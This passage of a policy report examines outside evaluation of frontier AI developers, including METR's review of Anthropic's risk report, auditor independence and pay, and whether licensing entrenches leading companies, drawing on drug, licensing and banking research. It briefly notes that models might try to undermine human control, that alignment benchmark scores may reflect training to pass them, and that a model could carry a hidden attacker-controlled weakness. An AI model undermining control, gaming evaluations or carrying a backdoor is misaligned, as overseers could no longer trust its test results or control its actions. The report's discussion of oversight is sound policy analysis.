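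METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In a public version in August, Anthropic said that AI was greatly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below twofold, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

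In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic did not drop METR afterward, and in October it announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. This is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive problem, in which a strict evaluator loses the client. However, Anthropic had just publicly promised stronger outside assessment, which made dropping its best-known critic harder than it would be for a company that had made no such promise.

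Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote this in September, and METR's findings in November weaken the suggestion that friendship prevents criticism. But METR still depends on Anthropic's permission to see the evidence and to publish it, so the findings do not answer his point about authority.

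### Standards for AI auditors

An accountant can check a company's books against published accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI evaluators have anything similar for loss of control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She points out that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to pass it. She wants companies to publish more evidence so that outside researchers can develop these methods.

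Lawmakers have legislated anyway. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, although frontier AI has no generally accepted ones yet. The law does require the report to disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign the report, which makes it harder for that person to shift responsibility to the firm.

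Several groups are trying to write the missing standards. In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. It does not cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Later that year, METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organizations formed the AI Evaluator Forum and published minimum conditions for the access, independence and transparency of outside evaluations. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched an institute that proposes four levels of assurance, based on how deeply an auditor can look into a company, so that readers could tell a brief review from a thorough one. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

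### Comparing the remedies

The evidence is strongest for random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, but only when they are used together. CAISI could run such a system by choosing an evaluator at random from a list of qualified firms and paying it from a levy on developers. If ten audits a year cost $5 million each, five developers would pay $10 million apiece, a small sum for companies that spend billions on AI. An evaluator would need to withdraw if it were assigned a company in which it had an interest. Government money or donations could replace the levy, although either could run out. METR's experience shows that financial independence does not give an evaluator control over the evidence.

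Rotating auditors has a weaker record. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite the state's three-year limit. Italian law made the dairy company Parmalat replace its main auditor in 1999, but the old firm kept auditing some subsidiaries, and managers used one of those subsidiaries to hide billions of euros in fake assets until 2003. An AI developer's new evaluator would also need months to learn the developer's systems, and in that time could miss things its predecessor would have noticed.

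Liability can punish a careless evaluator, but it can also lead evaluators to protect themselves in ways that don't improve their evaluations. The Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue over ratings printed in the official documents for a new security. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers print them. Because the SEC required those ratings for many asset-backed securities, public sales stalled, and within days the SEC staff said they would not enforce the requirement. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang later found that after the act the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, with no gain in accuracy. With only a few qualified AI evaluators, a strict liability rule might likewise lead them to refuse work or fill their reports with vague warnings.

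Nobody has tested guaranteed access for evaluators in an experiment, but other evidence supports it. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's implants or purchase records, and METR found a gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates because it could read both. A legal right of access would matter most at the companies least willing to give access voluntarily. Developers could reasonably insist on secure rooms and confidentiality, as Illinois allows.

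The case for a right to publish is less direct. The auditors in Gujarat reported to the regulator, not to the public, and factories still cut pollution because the regulator could punish them. Giving an evaluator's full report to an official who can act on it may therefore do more good than publishing it. Anthropic's June proposal would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information but generally let them publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them and their views on whether its redactions were appropriate. A regulator that also received the unredacted report could check the evidence that the public did not see. Under the terms of METR's work in November, Anthropic made the final decision on what evidence to publish.

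Some evidence supports limits on changing jobs. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who later went to work for companies they rated had given those companies unusually favorable ratings shortly before leaving. Moves into an evaluating firm can also cause trouble. KPMG hired staff from the audit oversight board, and some of them passed it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

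Under US law, a company that hires a member of its auditor's team for a senior financial job must wait a year before using that audit firm again. California dropped a similar 12-month limit from its AI auditor law. Frontier AI developers pay so well that some experts might avoid evaluation work if a ban closed off those jobs. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules together with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluation becomes a profession in its own right. A pooled fund could also pay departing evaluators part of their salary during the waiting period.

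## Whether licensing strengthens the leading companies

Critics expect licensing to protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new competitors, because the leading companies can most easily pay for audits, tests and waiting periods. But a license could help a newcomer, because customers who can't judge an unknown company's model might trust an official certificate. Economists have studied both effects for more than fifty years, mostly in other industries.

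### Protection from rivals or proof of quality

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. He reasoned that a powerful industry would prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

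Under this theory, regulation can also favor small companies, which often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%. Regulation also brings delays and gives outsiders a say in an industry's affairs, so a leading company may reasonably oppose it.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses.

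In 1970 another economist, George Akerlof, had described what can go wrong without a certificate. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $4,000. If buyers had an inspection they could trust, owners of good cars would sell again.

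Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, applies this reasoning to medicines. He calls drugs "credence goods" in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), because even a patient who recovers can't be sure the drug was the cause. If companies could sell drugs without approval, he argues, they would advertise instead of paying for careful trials, and bad drugs might drive out good ones.

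Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. In a simplified version, a drug has succeeded in four of ten trials, or 40%, and the regulator requires at least 41%, so the company must pay for another trial. If that trial succeeds, the estimated success rate rises to five in eleven, about 45%, and the regulator approves the drug. Doctors can then be more confident in the drug, so they prescribe more of it. Approval can thus enlarge a market even if it hardly improves the products.

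The model includes only one company and leaves out some of the costs of approval. It therefore can't show whether newcomers would get a share of the larger market.

*Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, a theoretical paper, argues that voluntary certification, which is meant to offer the same information as licensing without keeping anyone out, also reduces competition, though by less than licensing does.

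### New drugs after the 1962 law

The 1962 law that required American drug companies to prove their products work gave economists a chance to test these theories. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used earlier trends in prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs to forecast that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

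Peltzman then asked whether the law had saved patients from wasting money. If many of the older drugs had been useless, their sales should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. He had also considered Akerlof's kind of benefit, in which official approval raises demand enough to encourage more new drugs. The number of new drugs fell, which suggests that any such benefit was smaller than the added costs.

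Peltzman's forecast depended on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although his model accounted for most of that drop. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes Senate hearings in 1973 at which the FDA argued that Peltzman was counting the wrong thing, because the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change.

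Some of Peltzman's evidence also suggests that the law worked. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classified 16 of the 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. He considered this difference too uncertain to rely on. He dealt with drug safety, the public's main concern after thalidomide, in a separate study.

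In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon better separated the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. The cost of each new drug rose more in the United States. If the only cause had been that scientists were running out of easy discoveries, research should have become equally expensive in both countries. Grabowski and Vernon estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost.

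They also examined which companies still produced new drugs:

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs with new active ingredients | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation, weighted by sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The largest companies' share of innovation doubled while their share of total sales barely changed, probably because older drugs kept selling. AI models become obsolete much faster, so a loss of new competitors would show up in sales sooner. The table doesn't prove that the law caused the shift, since research was becoming more expensive in both countries.

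The benefits of strict testing can still outweigh its drawbacks. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared medical devices in the United States and Europe. The FDA requires proof that a device is safe and effective, while Europe's notified bodies certified only safety. For stents, which hold arteries open, they estimated that American requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would benefit from more testing.

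### The advantage of familiar applicants

Large drug companies also get faster answers from the FDA. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examines 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that never won approval. Two factors explained up to 70% of the large companies' advantage: reviewers already knew the companies that applied often, and the first drugs for a disease moved faster because patients were pressing for a treatment. The data did not consistently support the idea that political influence speeds approval.

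The FDA faces less pressure to approve a drug once patients already have a treatment. AIDS drugs that came after the first one, AZT, generally waited longer for approval, though some were arguably better. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) finds that early entrants can gain this advantage because they have captured the regulator, but also because the regulator is responding to patients.

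Even an honest licensing agency could favor the leading companies. By the time it tested OpenAI's tenth model, its staff would know the company's safeguards, documents and engineers. A newcomer with a safer model might wait longer for a license because the staff would have to learn these things about the new company from scratch.

The agency could reduce the gap by helping inexperienced applicants. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a study of an FDA program that gives extra guidance to companies with promising drugs. The program shortened the last stage of development most for less experienced companies, and the drugs were as safe as similar ones approved in the usual way.

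### Licensed workers and new banks

Research on licensed occupations, such as nursing and hairdressing, also supports parts of both theories. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that American workers who needed a license earned about 18% more than similar workers who did not, though some of the difference may reflect skills that their survey did not measure. Government certification, which doesn't bar uncertified people from working, had a much smaller effect on pay. Another study found that strict state rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%.

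Licensing can also save lives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by 6% to 7%.

Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to weigh the costs of licensing against the benefits by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. Customers valued the licensed services more, which offset about 80% of the increase in prices. But after including workers' training costs, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing caused a net loss of 12% of the total value the occupation created for workers and customers.

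Banking shows how easily people can blame regulation for too much. Congress tightened bank rules in 2010. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that the cost of the 2010 rules drove out many smaller banks.

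However, Adams and Gramlich (2014) estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates made banking less profitable. Interest rates later rose above 5%, yet only nine new banks opened in 2023, so low rates can't be the whole explanation either.

Jones and colleagues found that technology mattered most. Large banks can now serve distant customers online, which leaves fewer places where a new bank could succeed. Jones and colleagues estimate in one passage that substantially easing regulation and capital requirements would produce 13 more banks a year, and in another that it would produce five or six. Both numbers are tiny compared with the earlier average. One of their measures of regulation is crude because it counts pages of federal rules for the whole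 economy.

Frontier AI had only a handful of developers before any licensing law existed. If no new developers appeared after Congress passed a licensing law, the main reason might be the price of chips rather than the law.

### What compliance would cost an AI developer

A rough estimate shows which companies a license would burden most. Suppose a law requires a developer to get two outside audits a year at $5 million each. The developer also hires 25 people at $500,000 each, including benefits and overhead, and spends $2.5 million on computing for tests, for a total of $25 million a year.

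A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so compliance would add 18%. For a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $333 million, it would add 7.5%. Developers also pay for staff, failed experiments and smaller training runs, so total AI spending is a better basis for comparison:

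| Imaginary developer | Annual AI spending | Compliance cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| A small company that distills other companies' models | $20 million | 125% |
| A well-funded newcomer | $300 million | 8.3% |
| An established frontier developer | $2 billion | 1.25% |
| A market leader | $10 billion | 0.25% |

The real cost could be several times higher, especially if evaluators needed months with each model. It could also be lower, because leading developers already do much of this testing. Even so, the estimate suggests that compliance would be a minor barrier for frontier developers compared with the price of chips. Drug regulation was a much larger barrier because it roughly doubled the cost of a new product. A license that also covered small developers could put most of them out of business.

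Compliance would take up a larger share of a project's budget as training became cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the $139 million run will cost about $17 million in two years, which is less than the cost of a year of compliance. A law that covered models based on their abilities would then impose a large fixed cost on fairly cheap projects.

Lawmakers could charge for audits in proportion to AI spending. Suppose ten audits a year cost $50 million in total and the covered developers together spend $30 billion on AI. A newcomer that spent $300 million would pay $500,000. If five developers instead split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million.

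### Exemptions and the value of a certificate

Most proposals exempt small companies to protect startups, which spares them the heaviest burden but creates a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. Suppose a company with revenue just under the threshold could increase its sales by $2 million, but would then owe $25 million a year in compliance costs. If it keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $50 million in additional sales to break even. It might stop growing or sell itself to a larger developer that already pays these costs, and a sale would strengthen the leading companies.

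Companies respond to regulatory thresholds. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. An AI law could reduce this effect by phasing in its duties over two or three years, or by increasing them gradually with spending.

An exemption can also keep a small company from getting a useful certificate. A hospital may trust a famous developer because of its reputation, so a startup has more to gain from an official test. Some American open-weight developers already fear losing customers because their models haven't been officially tested. Letting exempt companies volunteer for the same tests at a subsidized price would address this.

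How much a certificate helps sales depends on what it covers. A hospital would pay for proof that a model won't leak patient records, because a leak would harm the hospital. It has less reason to pay for proof that the model won't help a stranger make a virus, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The argument that certificates enlarge markets is therefore weaker for the catastrophic risks that most AI licensing proposals address. The reason to test for those risks is public safety, regardless of the effect on sales.

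Buyers must also trust the process. Carpenter gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that a senior FDA official approved over the objections of an advisory committee and others at the agency. Some insurers refused to pay for it because they doubted it worked. Careful buyers might likewise give no weight to an AI certificate that companies obtained through political connections.

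### Delay and early access

Delay could hurt a newcomer more than compliance costs would. A two-month review would cost $80 million for a startup that spends $40 million a month and has no product on the market. That is more than three years of the compliance costs estimated above. An established developer would also lose sales from its new model, but it would still earn money from the old one.

Equal delays would leave the order of releases unchanged but give existing models more time without new competition. Unequal delays would be worse for newcomers. If the agency reviewed a familiar developer's model in one month and a newcomer's in three, the newcomer's model might be a generation behind when it went on sale. A fixed deadline for every applicant would limit the familiar developer's advantage if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

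Early access can also give customers an advantage. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, those partners could start building products while their competitors waited. For a security company, a month might be enough to find flaws in a client's software and win the contract to fix them. Officials who want partners with security teams and established relationships would tend to choose large customers, but they could reserve some places for smaller companies and universities that meet published security requirements.

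### Influence over rules and evaluators

A leading company can gain more from a rule's wording than from a formal vote on it. Carpenter recalled research by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec on the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. Much of the discussion of that rule took place before the public could comment. Regulators held hundreds of meetings before they published a draft, and Carpenter estimated that about 90% were with large financial companies, their law firms or their trade associations.

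Carpenter also cited work by Brian Libgober, which found that the share prices of banks that met with the Federal Reserve rose unusually fast when the Fed announced its proposed rules. This suggests that the proposals were good news for those banks, but it doesn't prove that the meetings changed the text. Carpenter wants regulators to meet regularly with consumer and labor groups at this early stage.

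Dentists in North Carolina used their control over the scope of licensing to remove competitors. Practicing dentists held most seats on the state's dental board. State law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop offering it. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it.

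An AI standards body could exclude competitors less openly, for example by requiring developers to keep monitoring released models. A requirement like this, which appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047, would in practice rule out open-weight releases. It might have a sound safety purpose and still benefit the companies that helped write it. The body could let members with a commercial interest advise on such a rule but not vote on it.

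A shortage of evaluators could have the same effect. If four evaluators can each carry out three audits a year and five leading developers need two each, the leaders take ten of the 12 audits, leaving enough for only one newcomer that also needs two. The leaders could also book audits years ahead. Four accounting firms audit nearly all large companies, but those companies don't have to compete with their rivals for permission to sell their products. An AI regulator could set aside some audits for first-time applicants or have its own staff test their systems.

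### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

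The reply is convincing for startups that build products with Anthropic's models, but less so for well-funded companies that want to build a competing model. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover some of these companies before they had any revenue. This makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it earns money, but it would also raise a new competitor's costs.

Anthropic's proposal would apply to Anthropic too and would let the government stop the company's releases. That makes the simplest version of Sacks's charge less likely but doesn't refute it, since a company can benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals more. Sam Altman's record doesn't fit a simple theory of capture either, since he turned against mandatory approval between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI remained a market leader.

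Carpenter says that capture is hard to prove because nobody can observe what an uncaptured agency would have done in the same situation. Particular provisions are easier to judge than motives. A duty to test for biological weapons has an obvious purpose, but lawmakers can ask why a newcomer should pay as much for it as a company thirty times its size. Public or pooled funding for evaluators, which Anthropic has suggested, could lower newcomers' costs if the largest developers paid the most. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, the plan Sacks preferred, would itself give industry seats on the board that defines a frontier model.

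### Foreign models and the limits of a domestic license

A license protects the leading American companies only if customers can't easily switch to another supplier. If American developers raised their prices or had to wait for approval to release their models, a customer could download an open-weight Chinese model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and run it on rented servers. This competition limits both how much the leaders could gain from licensing and how much safety a domestic license can provide.

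The government could require a license from foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, and from American cloud companies that offer foreign models. It could do little about an engineer who had already downloaded a foreign model. The rule would therefore affect hospitals and banks, which usually obey the law, more than criminals.

American developers might release their models abroad while they waited for approval at home, as drug companies did after 1962. Of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain from 1972 to 1974, about two thirds either came to the United States later or were still unavailable there when Grabowski and Vernon wrote. Large multinational companies could launch drugs abroad first more easily than small ones, which added to their advantage.

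Foreign competition also gives the leading American companies a reason to ask for import bans. OpenAI called in March 2025 for bans on Chinese models that create privacy and security risks, and Sen. Josh Hawley had introduced a bill that January to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Neither proposal depended on a licensing law, but a licensing requirement would strengthen the companies' case because they could complain that foreign competitors avoided costs American companies had to pay.

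Stigler treated tariffs as another way to control entry. He argued that a tariff alone may not protect an industry for long, because higher prices attract new domestic companies. A domestic license alone leaves foreign competitors in the market. A strict license combined with an import ban would keep out both new domestic companies and foreign competitors, so it would give the leading companies the most protection.

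Some restrictions on foreign models may still be justified. A model could contain a hidden weakness that lets an attacker control it, or it could give useful help with a biological weapon. The government could test for these dangers and restrict any model that failed, wherever its developer was based, much as Hassabis's standards body would. A ban on every Chinese model would also remove models that would pass, and American customers would lose some of the cheapest alternatives to the market leaders' models.
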